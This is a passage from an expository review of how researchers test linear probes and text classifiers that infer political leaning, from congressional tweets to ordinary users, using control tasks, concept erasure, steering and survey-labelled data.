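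They trained a logistic regression on pairs of adjacent words and, for comparison, a recursive autoencoder. This is an early kind of neural network that combines representations of words into representations of sentences. They also tried a method for adapting a classifier to new text. It learns to fill in missing words in unlabeled text from both the training source and the new one, so phrases that occur together get similar representations. To limit the effect of changing issues, they trained and tested only on texts from the same year. The table gives the AUC of classifiers trained on the Congressional Record.

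| Test texts | Word pairs | Word pairs with adaptation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Record | 0.83 | | 0.81 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| RationalWiki and Conservapedia | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The classifiers transferred partly to the news sites and not at all to the encyclopedias. The neural network did almost as well as the word-pair classifier on speech from Congress but clearly worse on the news sites, so a more complex representation doesn't necessarily transfer better. But this network had learned from far less text than a modern language model, so the comparison is a poor guide to how well probes would transfer.

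Leakage may also have inflated the 0.83, because Yan and colleagues don't say that they kept each member's speeches in one fold. The same problem affects the comparison between news sites, because all the liberal articles come from one publication and all the conservative ones from another.

A follow-up paper, *The Congressional Classification Challenge* (Yan, Das and colleagues, 2019), reports that a classifier trained on *New York* magazine and Breitbart reached an AUC of 0.71 on Salon and Townhall. This is only slightly better than the 0.67 to 0.69 for classifiers trained on Congress, even though the training and test texts both came from political news sites. When the training and test texts came from the same pair of sites, the AUC was about 0.92. Most of the loss on Salon and Townhall therefore seems to come from testing on new sources rather than from training on politicians.

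Politicians' language may match the news sites' language unusually well because journalists pick it up. Yan and colleagues looked at new three-word phrases that appeared both in Congress and on the two sites, and found that half reached the sites at least six days after their first use in Congress. Ordinary users may not pick up phrases this way, since Barberá and colleagues found that Congress had almost no influence on what a random sample of Twitter users discussed.

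Transfer to the news sites also varied by topic. The 2019 paper sorted the texts into 40 topics and trained a separate classifier for each. Classifiers that did well within Congress, such as those for health insurance and climate change, generally did better on the news sites. Researchers can use this to choose promising topics before they have any labels for the new text. The paper's abstract reports some success in predicting the leaning of the encyclopedias with classifiers trained on Congress, but its results for the encyclopedias range from 0.47 to 0.49, no better than guessing.

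### Rankings that disagree, and a test of why

As an example of how researchers might use such classifiers, Yan and colleagues (2017) ranked the 500 most active Wikipedia administrators from liberal to conservative, based on everything they had added to articles on US politics. They produced three rankings, using classifiers trained on text from Congress, the news sites and the partisan encyclopedias. The rank correlations between the three lists were −0.005, 0.005 and −0.073, about the size that chance alone produces with 500 people. The administrator whom the congressional classifier ranked as the most liberal came 282nd and 487th on the other lists.

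At least two of the three rankings must be nearly useless as measures of the administrators' politics, and possibly all three are. One reason could be that Wikipedia requires neutral writing, so the edits may reveal little about the administrators' opinions. Each classifier still produced a complete ranking, and a researcher who had used only one could not have told from its scores whether the ranking was valid.

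Yan and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor transfer. Either the adaptation method had failed to find a political concept that all the sources share, or the sources' labels stand for different concepts. To test this, they trained classifiers on congressional speeches and a growing share of the labeled Salon and Townhall articles, then tested them on the remaining articles. If "Republican speech" and "Townhall article" stood for the same concept, adding the congressional speeches should have improved accuracy, or at least not reduced it. The speeches never improved accuracy, and they reduced it once the training data included at least 10 percent of the articles. Restricting the classifiers to phrases that were reasonably common in both sources made the results worse.

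Yan and colleagues conclude that the concepts differ. The experiment supports this if a concept means a set of weights for phrases, because no single set suited both sources. It is weaker evidence that the sources share no political content. Their data contain about 11 congressional texts for every article, so the speeches may have had too much influence on the weights. Congress and Salon could also express the same position in different words, which a classifier based on word pairs would treat as unrelated. The shared position might be easier to find in a language model's activations.

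### Partisan intensity and ideology

A classifier that identifies someone's party correctly could still mislead a researcher who uses its score to measure how extreme that person is. The 2019 paper examined this for the 2013–14 House of Representatives, using floor speeches by 401 members and press releases by 202. Classifiers predicted party well from all of a member's text combined, with an AUC of 0.94 for speeches and 0.98 for press releases. A classifier trained on either type of text worked about as well on the other.

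Yan and colleagues then trained models to predict members' DW-NOMINATE scores from the same texts, testing each model on a member left out of its training. The predictions separated the parties well but had little relation to the actual scores within each party. After controlling for party, a member's predicted score from speeches also had almost no relation to the one from press releases. The two predictions should have agreed if they measured how conservative a Republican is.

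The paper shows these relationships in plots without giving correlations, and its abstract calls ideology within a party "completely unpredictable". That is probably too strong, since Rheault and Cochrane's model ordered senators of the same party somewhat better than chance. But if a probe trained on party labels scores one user 0.9 and another 0.6, the first may just have written more like a party's speeches, without holding stronger views.

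One measure in the paper did correlate closely with DW-NOMINATE within each party. It estimates legislators' positions from which Twitter users follow them, without using anything the legislators write.

### Users who reported their own ideology

In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) object that Cohen and Ruths's labels for modest users may be wrong because strangers assigned them. Instead, they recruited American Twitter users through a survey company and asked them to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. After excluding people who chose "apathetic" or "other", they had 3,539 users and up to 3,200 tweets from each. These labels record what people call themselves, which can differ from the policies they favor.

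The comparison data were tweets by 13,651 users who followed four prominent politicians on one side and none of four on the other. Researchers often use such followers, who are not politicians themselves, as examples of liberals and conservatives. Political terms made up nearly 3 percent of the followers' words, compared with 0.76 percent for survey participants at either end of the scale and 0.36 percent for moderates.

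Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues trained classifiers on the followers and tested them on pairs of groups from the survey. They used either 234 political terms or 500 clusters of words with similar uses, which cover all subjects. The table compares the AUC of these classifiers with that of classifiers trained on the same survey groups as the test. (The caption in the paper reverses the training and test groups, but only the version in its text fits the discussion of the results.)

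| Groups to distinguish | Political terms: trained on same groups | Political terms: trained on followers | Word clusters: trained on same groups | Word clusters: trained on followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative and very liberal | 0.785 | 0.766 | 0.785 | 0.708 |
| Conservative and liberal | 0.679 | 0.677 | 0.662 | 0.627 |
| Moderately conservative and moderately liberal | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.581 | 0.571 |
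| Conservative and liberal followers | | 0.972 | | 0.891 |

With political terms, the follower-trained classifier's AUC fell from 0.972 to between 0.625 and 0.766 when tested on survey participants. Classifiers trained on the participants did hardly better, and they did worse for the moderate groups. Most of the drop was therefore because the participants were harder to tell apart, as in the first section's invented example. However, the follower-trained classifier had more than ten times as much training data, which may have offset some of the performance lost by learning from a different population.

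The word clusters transferred less well, especially for the groups at the ends of the scale. The clusters can reflect hobbies, tone and other habits that distinguish the two sets of followers but may not distinguish liberals from conservatives in general. A probe can pick up the same habits, because activations represent them too.

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues also added the followers' tweets to the survey training data, using a method that gives each feature one weight shared by both populations and a separate weight for each. Classifiers using political terms then distinguished all three pairs of groups slightly better, with the AUC for the moderate groups rising from 0.590 to 0.613. For classifiers using word clusters, the AUC fell for all three pairs. Simply pooling the data gave worse results than this method. This suggests that the two populations share some political vocabulary,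 and that the harm in Yan and colleagues' experiment may be partly due to how they combined their sources.

The survey participants' politics also showed in what they wrote about other subjects. Very conservative users, for example, wrote more about God, prayer and family, and moderate conservatives used more religious language than moderate liberals. A classifier trained on politicians would learn this only if the parties in Congress differed in the same way. With all types of features combined, the predictions correlated at only 0.37 with people's positions on the scale, excluding the moderates in the middle. The best classifier for choosing among all seven positions was right 27.6 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for always guessing the most common one.

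### Scaling citizens with candidates' vocabulary

Politicians' vocabulary proved more useful in a study by Temporão and colleagues (2018), *Ideological Scaling of Social Media Users*. They studied elections in Canada, New Zealand and Quebec, using tweets by candidates and by citizens who had answered policy questions on a voting-advice website. Their method doesn't need party labels. It assumes that person i uses phrase w an expected number of times equal to

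exp(sᵢ + p_w + xᵢθ_w)

Here sᵢ reflects how much the person writes, p_w how common the phrase is, xᵢ the person's position and θ_w how the phrase's use varies with position. If θ_w = 0.7, someone at position 1 uses the phrase about twice as often as someone at 0 who writes the same amount. Temporão and colleagues first estimated p_w and θ_w from the candidates' tweets. They then held these fixed and found the sᵢ and xᵢ that best fit each citizen's tweets.

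They compared the resulting positions with the citizens' answers to the policy questions. They also estimated the phrase weights from the citizens' own tweets and, separately, estimated positions from which candidates each citizen followed, without using any text.

| Correlation with survey positions | Canada 2015 | New Zealand 2014 | Quebec 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates' phrases and weights | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
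| Candidates' phrases, citizens' weights | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| All phrases, citizens' weights | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Candidates followed | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Weights from the candidates worked better than weights from the citizens in all three elections, though the difference in New Zealand was tiny and the sample there was only 123 people. Learning from politicians can therefore help when citizens' own text contains too much that isn't political. Temporão and colleagues had no labels showing which differences among citizens were political, and the candidates' tweets partly made up for that. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues' political terms may have transferred well for the same reason.

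The correlations are still low. In Canada, the text-based positions account for about 18 percent of the variance in survey positions, and in Quebec for about 4 percent. Temporão and colleagues call the correlations "weak to moderate" and infer that the text mostly captures something other than the ideology the survey measures. Noise in the survey can't be the main reason, because data on which candidates people followed predicted the same answers much better. In Quebec, part of the problem may be that parties compete over independence as well as left and right, so the main difference in the candidates' language may combine the two.

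The citizens were also unusually engaged in politics. Each followed at least three candidates and had used at least 25 phrases from the candidates' vocabulary, criteria that a typical chatbot user would not have met. Some of those phrases may have come from retweets of the candidates.

### What language models change

In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) tested classifiers based on small language models on 12 political datasets. One dataset consists of tweets by Democratic and Republican politicians. They credit it to Jacob van Steyn, and it appears to be the one Tam trained her probe on.

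The tests covered several existing classifiers, including *distilbert-political-tweets*, which was trained only on politicians' tweets. Scores are F1 times 100, and guessing gives about 50.

| Test texts | F1 |
|---|---|
| Statements of an ideology, written by GPT-4 | 81 |
| Politicians' tweets | 74 |
| Short political statements, written by GPT-4 | 73 |
| Descriptions of political podcasts | 71 |
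| Party platforms | 62 |
| News articles (seven datasets) | 53–61 |

The 74 on politicians' tweets is well below the model's 90.8 percent accuracy on senators' tweets from 2021, but those tweets came from the same collection as its training data. Its best result was on statements that GPT-4 wrote to represent an ideology. Such statements probably express typical positions more plainly than real people do, so a researcher who tested a classifier only on them would overestimate its accuracy on users' messages.

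Volf and Simko also fine-tuned several models on 2,000 of the politicians' tweets and tested them on the other datasets. RoBERTa, a general language model from 2019, scored 73.7 on new tweets from the politicians and averaged 57.7 on the other datasets. POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa with further training on political news, scored 74.8 and 66.7. The further training made almost no difference on politicians' tweets but added 9 points elsewhere, so testing only on politicians' tweets would not have shown which model transferred better.

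Some of those 9 points may come from the model having seen some of the test articles during its earlier training, since most of the other datasets consist of news and one comes from the researchers who built POLITICS. The gain on chat messages could be smaller.

Variety in the training data also helped. Volf and Simko trained a larger model, DeBERTa V3 large, on nine datasets that did not include the politicians' tweets. It scored 71.3 on those tweets, compared with 62 for POLITICS trained on the same data. When the training data included these tweets, the larger model scored 82.1. This experiment tests transfer to politicians instead of from them, and none of the 12 datasets consists of posts by ordinary users.

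Larger language models can also classify texts without learning from party labels. *Semantic Scaling* (2024) uses a language model to classify documents by their meaning, which produces data resembling survey answers. A statistical model then estimates each author's position from these data. The method's estimates of Twitter users' policy preferences reproduced the results of Tweetscores, an existing measure based on the accounts people follow. Researchers must decide beforehand whether to measure support for policies or feelings toward the parties.

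## Tests that separate the candidate concepts

A drop in accuracy on new people doesn't show which cues a classifier relied on. Researchers can look for those cues by testing a probe on congressional texts where position, rhetoric, topic and style don't all indicate the same party.

### Dividing the data differently

Keeping all of an author's texts in one fold takes almost no extra work. If the AUC is lower than with random folds, the probe had partly learned to recognize individual authors. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, a 2026 paper on detecting anxiety, cites research on authorship tasks in which sharing users between training and test data raised performance by 5 to 10 percentage points. Çöltekin and colleagues would ideally also train and test on different parties, so that a classifier of left and right couldn't succeed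 by recognizing a party. That is impossible with Congress because it has only two parties. Even with author-grouped folds, the probe's AUC can therefore still come from anything a party's members share, including all four candidate concepts.

Politicians who switch parties are a further check, because the speaker stays the same while the label changes. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (Sulollari, Karan and Roth, 2026) reports on a German language model trained to recognize parties, with each member's speeches kept in one fold. Members who switched usually began to sound like their new party only after the switch, which fixed personal habits can't explain. But most of them joined newly founded parties, which had no established language to adopt beforehand. Switchers' votes tend to change too, so the new language could reflect new positions or just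 new talking points.

One can test whether the probe has learned the language of government and opposition by training it on tweets from one presidency and testing it on tweets from the next, much as Hirst and colleagues did with Canadian parliaments. Some loss of accuracy is normal with any gap in time, so the result should be compared with the loss over an equal gap within one presidency. This test would not show whether the probe relies on attacks on named rivals. Replacing the names of politicians and parties with placeholders and retraining the probe would show how much the names contribute to its accuracy.

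To test whether a probe relies on topic, one can train it on tweets about everything except, for example, immigration, and test it on immigration tweets alone. The test tweets share a broad topic, so differences in topic can't help the probe much, although narrower subjects within immigration still might. A low AUC could mean that the probe relied on topic, or that it learned positions on other issues that don't carry over to immigration. Training a second probe on immigration tweets alone shows whether they contain a partisan signal that the first probe missed.

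A related check needs no retraining. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, split the AUC by group, and the same formula works for topics:

AUC = Σ ω_gh AUC_gh

Here AUC_gh is the AUC over pairs of a Republican text on topic g and a Democratic text on topic h, and ω_gh is the share of all pairs that are of this kind. When g = h, both texts are on the same topic. Such pairs are rare in a collection with many topics, so the overall AUC can be high even if the probe does badly on them.

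To test whether the probe learned more than the party label, one can average its scores for each member and, within each party, correlate the averages with DW-NOMINATE scores, which are based on votes. A probe that had learned only the party label would show no correlation beyond chance. With 250 members in a party, chance often produces values of up to about 0.12 in either direction. A clear correlation still wouldn't prove that the probe had learned ideology, because members with more extreme voting records may also attack opponents more or tweet more about the border. Nor would a weak one rule ideology out, since protest votes give some of the most progressive Democrats moderate DW-NOMINATE scores.

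### Changing the texts

Another test is to rewrite each tweet in plain language while keeping the position it expresses. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can reveal in a study of a different concept, using probes that detect harmful requests to a chatbot. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were over 99 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the collections they had trained on, but one of them recognized only 29 percent of the harmful prompts in a different collection.

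To find out why, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probe correctly classified only 20.6 percent of these requests as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased them, the figure rose to 96.0 percent. The probe had evidently relied on the phrasing of harmful requests. These figures don't show whether it would still catch harmful requests after the same rephrasing, a test that would be closer to rewording a politician's speech while keeping the stance.

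Rewriting tweets in two steps helps separate campaign style from party rhetoric. The first step removes hashtags, slogans and invitations. The second also removes attacks and replaces party phrases such as "death tax". A fall in AUC after the first step indicates that the probe relied on campaign style, and a further fall after the second indicates that it also relied on party rhetoric. If a new probe trained on the rewritten tweets does well where the old one failed, the activations still separate the parties, but the old probe relied on the original wording.

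Human readers have to check the rewrites, because many attacks on a president contain no policy position, and a language model asked to preserve one may invent it. Small artifacts in the rewrites can also change a probe's results. When Devbunova had ordinary requests rewritten as test questions, some rewrites accidentally included answers, and her probe classified 55 to 70 percent of them as tests. After she removed the answers, it classified 94 to 95 percent as tests.

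Minimal pairs change a single factor, as in the minimum-wage sentences in the first section. The quantity of interest is the difference in score,

Δs = w·(h₂ − h₁)

which one can divide by the distance between the average Democratic and Republican tweet. If reversing the position on the minimum wage moves the score by a tenth of that distance, and swapping the party under attack moves it by half, the probe is more sensitive to the target than to the policy.

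The sentences in a "should raise" / "should not raise" pair differ in negation as well as politics, so other pairs should put the negation on the liberal side ("should not cut food aid"). If the probe uses the last token's activation, both sentences in a pair should also end in the same words.

Each concept needs more than one wording, because a direction can depend heavily on the wording used to build it. Noël built directions representing whether a model is being tested. Two directions built from different wordings had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, while directions built from the same wording but different test items had a similarity of 0.9995.

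*Framing the Narrative* (2026) provides pairs of political questions that differ in a contested term or a built-in assumption. Contested terms shifted the stance in the models' answers by an average of 0.88 points on the paper's scale, and assumptions by 1.22. According to the paper, its multiple-choice statements were written independently of each other, so pairs of them don't isolate a single change.

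### What each concept predicts

The table shows what to expect from a probe that has learned only one of the four concepts. "Holds" means the AUC stays about the same.

| Test | Ideology | Party rhetoric | Topic salience | Campaign style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next presidency | Holds | Falls, perhaps below 0.5 | Falls if the agenda changes | Holds |
| Held-out topic | Holds if positions on different issues share a direction | Holds | Falls to about 0.5 | Holds |
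| Vote scores within a party | Clear correlation | Weak correlation | Weak correlation | Little or none |
| Plain rewrite with the same stance | Holds | Falls at the second step | Holds | Falls at the first step |
| Change that moves the score most | Opposite position | Different party under attack | Different issue | Added slogans and hashtags |

The tests in the first two rows give the same result whether a probe has learned ideology or campaign style, so a probe could pass both by recognizing hashtags. The rewrites would distinguish such a probe from one that had learned ideology. A real probe has probably learned a mixture, in which case the size of each effect matters more than whether the effect exists.

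### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A researcher trains a party probe on congressional tweets, using training sets of the same size each time. In the last three rows, no author appears in both the training and test data.

| Training and test data | AUC | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–20, random folds | 0.93 | 2.09 |
| 2017–20, each author in one fold | 0.86 | 1.53 |
| Trained on 2017–18, tested on 2019–20 | 0.83 | 1.35 |
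| Trained on 2019–20, tested on 2021–22 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The last column converts each AUC into the distance between the parties' average scores, in standard deviations, using the bell-curve formula from the first section. Equal changes in AUC don't correspond to equal changes in this distance.

The fall from 0.93 to 0.86 measures how much the probe had gained from recognizing authors. The fall to 0.83 comes from changes in topics and slogans over a two-year gap under one president. The last row has the same gap, but Joe Biden has replaced Donald Trump, so the further fall to 0.71 is attributable to the parties' new roles.

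Role language helped the probe before the change and hurt it afterward, so only half of that last drop measures how much the probe had relied on those roles. Suppose role language adds r to the separation before the change and subtracts r afterward, and everything else contributes S. Then S + r = 1.35 and S − r = 0.78, so r is about 0.28 and S about 1.07. Role language had therefore supplied about a fifth of the original separation, and without it the AUC would be about 0.77.

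S still includes rivals' names, lasting differences in topic, and style, so the 0.77 isn't a measure of ideology. The estimate of r is also uncertain, because the pandemic changed the agenda between the two periods and the parties' roles shifted during Trump's term when Democrats took control of the House in 2019. Training on the later years and testing on the earlier ones would show whether the result depends on the direction of the change.

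### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorizing labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with probes that identify parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

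A linear probe trained on activations from ELMo, an early language model, reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy on the real task alone would not distinguish the two probes.

The equivalent control task for a party probe is the one described earlier, which assigns each politician a random party. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same control label. This objection is weaker here because nearly every politician has one party throughout.

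Judging layers by selectivity could also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Tam reports that AUC rises across Llama's layers, and part of that rise could likewise come from authors becoming easier to recognize. Running the author control at each layer would show how much.

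Another control shuffles party labels among tweets on the same topic. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn how often each party discusses each topic, but nothing about how they discuss it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes' AUC was on average 0.284 higher than the control's.

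### Word-count baselines

A control task with random labels can't show whether a probe relies on superficial cues that correlate with the real labels. In the test set that Noël examined, a classifier using only word counts separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993. With shuffled labels it scored 0.515, which is near chance, so the shuffled-label check alone would not have revealed the problem. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore calls for both a random-label task and a comparison with the best classifier that can be built from surface differences.

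*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only to the extent that it beats the best text-only baseline. That margin can be small. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe was 63.6 percent accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described. A word-count classifier was 54.6 percent accurate, and chance was 10 percent. The word-count classifier therefore achieved more than four fifths of the probe's advantage over chance.

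A language model's advantage over word counts shows that context matters. Sulollari and colleagues found that their word-count model tended to assign Social Democrats' speeches to a right-wing party if they mentioned immigration, even when the speaker favored immigration. The language model did better, and among the four largest parties its advantage was greatest for the two on the left. Its F1 score for the Social Democrats was 0.89, against 0.78 for word counts, while for the far-right Freedom Party the scores were 0.88 and 0.87. These are scores for speakers, averaged over all their speeches. The comparison isn't exact because the two models used different forms of cross-validation. Still, the pattern suggests that the language model relied less on topic, though it could have learned each party's tone.

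### Erasing a known concept

If a researcher suspects that a probe relies on a particular cue, one option is to remove the cue from the activations and train the probe again. The standard method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). It replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)

where μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^−½ rescales the activations so that their entries are uncorrelated and vary equally. P picks out the direction in which the rescaled activations vary with the concept, and Σ^½ restores the original scale. Afterward, texts with and without the concept have the same average activation, so on the data used for fitting, no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while achieving this.

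Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used LEACE to erase information about the source of political texts so that they could be grouped by subject. Senators' tweets and bill summaries at first fell into separate clusters because they were different kinds of text. After erasure, the clusters contained more of a mix of the two. In a test with bill summaries and newspaper articles, erasure raised cluster purity, which measures how far each cluster keeps to one policy area, from 0.380 to 0.549 for one of the models. The researchers caution that erasure may also alter content correlated with the source.

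That caution is crucial for party probes, because the cues a researcher would want to erase are correlated with party. He and colleagues prove that if a concept is associated with the label, erasing it across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the label or leave the concept detectable among texts with the same label. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes a variant that protects the label's signal, but He and colleagues show that the same limit applies to it.

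This result can be misleading. Suppose half of all tweets attack the president, and Republicans wrote 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. A probe that responds only to policy positions has an AUC of 0.89. Attacking tweets have a higher average score because Republicans wrote most of them. LEACE removes this difference by lowering the scores of attacking tweets relative to the others. The AUC then falls to about 0.65 by He and colleagues' formulas, which assume that scores follow bell curves and that LEACE changes them in no other way. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the probe had relied on attacks.

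He and colleagues propose an alternative that removes only the differences associated with the concept within each label group. In the example, it would erase the differences between attacking and non-attacking tweets within each party. The policy probe would keep its AUC, while the AUC of a probe that used only attacks would fall to chance.

The new method was tested on chest X-rays, where about 88 percent of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others. Ordinary LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict, yet the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The new method recovered most of the lost accuracy for linear probes. For politicians' speech, it would require labels for both party and cue, and examples of every combination. It couldn't separate party from attacks on the president if only one party ever made them.

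### What steering can establish

All these tests concern what a probe can detect, not what the language model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating a probe's success as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the activations. If adding a direction changes the generated text, and random directions of the same length don't, the direction has a causal effect. Identifying the concept behind the effect is harder. Suppose the probe direction is a mixture:

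w = a·(stance) + b·(tone) + c·(partisan names)

Adding w to an activation adds all three parts at once. According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), when a model represents more concepts than an activation has entries, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same direction, so the direction alone isn't enough to identify the mixture.

When the model was steered left on Tam's prompt about a $15 minimum wage, it cited the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, for the claim that the policy would raise earnings for about 41 million workers. When steered right, it cited the libertarian Cato Institute for the claim that the policy would cost the average family $1,200 a year. The conclusion, the argument and the authority all changed, so the text doesn't show which change caused the others.

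Style alone is a poor explanation when steering reverses a model's position. Steering along a direction that encoded only tone should make the model argue the same case more angrily or more formally, not turn support for Medicare for All into opposition. Kim and colleagues found steering most reliable on immigration and abortion and least reliable on free speech and trust in science. They suggest that opinions on the first two vary more widely. The effect of a pure tone direction should depend less on the issue.

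These points make it likely that the directions include something about positions. But a model that starts writing like a Republican politician will probably also take Republican positions, because the two go together in its training data. The reversal could then result from imitating a party. Kim and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because GPT-4o rated the essays' overall slant, which depends on vocabulary as well as position. Some of Tam's reversals also went in the wrong direction.

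Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that one can't identify a unique steering direction from a model's behavior. Some changes to an activation have almost no effect on the output, so adding them to a steering vector makes little difference. In the same Llama model that Tam used, adding random perpendicular directions had a negligible effect for traits such as formality and politeness (an average of 0.12 standard deviations). Two sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54) also had similar effects. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure compares the vectors only with each other, so two vectors that both did very little would also pass.

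More restricted experiments could distinguish imitating a party from taking a stance. One could steer the model while allowing it to answer only "support" or "oppose". This would prevent slogans and invented quotations, though the model might still be imitating a party. One could also use minimal pairs to build separate directions for stance, party names and style, and remove each in turn from the probe direction before steering. If the answer on Medicare for All still reverses after the stance direction is removed, the reversal probably comes from imitating a party.

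## Checking a probe on ordinary users' text

Tests on congressional text can show which cues a probe relies on, but not how often it is right about people outside Congress. To measure that, a researcher needs a sample of the people the probe will score, with labels that don't come from their writing.

### Choosing the target

A person's party identity, self-described ideology and issue positions may not line up. A voter might be a registered Republican, call himself a moderate and want higher taxes on the rich. Party identity is the fairest first test for a probe trained on party labels, because that is what the probe learned to predict. Anyone who wants to call the probe's score "ideology" should also compare it with answers to policy questions, separately among Democrats and Republicans.

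Some researchers care less about a user's politics than about what the model infers and acts on, as in Tam's argument about chatbots following their users. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT invented people's remarks through its memory and custom instructions, without stating their politics, and its answers matched the views it could infer. A probe can correctly detect such an inference even when the inference is wrong about the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues showed people what a set of probes indicated about them while they chatted. The display identified one man as a woman, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him.

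The model may not use what the probe detects, as *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes for probes of user attributes. To test a claim about the model, researchers therefore need to compare the probe's scores with the model's answers. They need labels for the users if the claim is about the users.

### Labels from surveys

The best labels come from surveys whose respondents agree to have their answers linked to their text. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues paid participants $3 for a 15-minute survey that also asked for their Twitter handle. After paying, they asked participants whether the handle was their own. They also manually checked every verified account and every account with more than 2,000 followers to remove celebrities and companies.

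Chatbot conversations are private, but users can export and donate them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants used the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to request their ChatGPT histories. They uploaded these to the researchers' website and then filled in a survey. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected complete histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A group of 212 Indian users also reported their voting preference in the 2024 general election.

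An open-weight language model predicted users' voting preference from these ChatGPT histories with an F1 score of 0.52. It did worse with the same people's Google searches (0.46) and YouTube searches (0.43). But of the six traits it tried to predict from the ChatGPT histories, voting preference was the hardest. The study also tested a model's guesses from text rather than a probe, and its users were Indian. The same design with American users would test Tam's probe directly.

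In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants used a chatbot for a while and then rated how accurately models described their political views. These ratings are weaker evidence than survey answers, because people may accept a vague or flattering description. Asking people about their politics before they see any description avoids this problem.

### Why hashtags and annotators' guesses select easy cases

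Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 5 percent of people state their political preference online, and add that those who do are very likely to be activists. A test set built from partisan hashtags or profiles leaves out almost everyone else. In their study, a classifier trained on moderate conservatives and moderate liberals, using only political terms, had an AUC of 0.590 on other people from the same two groups. The same classifier had an AUC of 0.891 on followers of prominent politicians, so the difference comes from the people tested.

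*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* labeled Reddit users by whether they were well received in a conservative or a Democratic forum. Five annotators guessed each user's side from a sample of comments, and the majority guess matched the label 92 percent of the time. This agreement supports the labels, but it also shows that these users' politics are unusually easy to recognize.

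The problem is worse when the annotators' guesses are the labels. Suppose 20 percent of users reveal their politics clearly, and a probe classifies 90 percent of them correctly but only 55 percent of the rest. If annotators can label only the first group, the measured accuracy is 90 percent, while the accuracy for all users is 62 percent. A probe can also make the same stereotyped errors as the annotators. If both associate prayer with Republicans, both will classify a religious Democrat as a Republican, and the probe's error will count as a correct answer.

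### AUC for different users and topics

A single AUC can hide large differences between users, so a researcher should report AUC separately for each level of political engagement. A survey question about interest in politics measures engagement better than how extreme people say they are. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues conclude that self-reported extremity reflects engagement more than ideology.

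Error rates for each party matter too, because AUC alone can't show whether a probe is less accurate for one party than another. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), GPT-4o inferred the politics of the people behind 1,384 Twitter accounts with survey labels, and was significantly less accurate for conservatives than for liberals and moderates.

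Non-political text also needs its own test, preferably divided by topic. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, GPT-4o predicted the party of debate-website users from debates about religion almost as well as from debates about politics (F1 of 0.742 and 0.750). It did worse on sports, music and fashion. On Reddit, words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" made it more confident. A probe trained on congressional tweets probably has few chances to learn cues like these.

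The test should also use the same amount of text as the probe will have in practice, because a probe that works on a year of messages may be nearly useless on a single message. For non-political Reddit comments, GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 0.606 for single texts to 0.799 after the researchers combined its most confident predictions for each user.

### Calibration and the zero point

A probe is calibrated if about 70 percent of the users to whom it gives a 70 percent chance of being Republican really are Republicans. To calibrate a probe with score s for new users, one can fit two numbers to their labels:

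P(Republican | s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + c))

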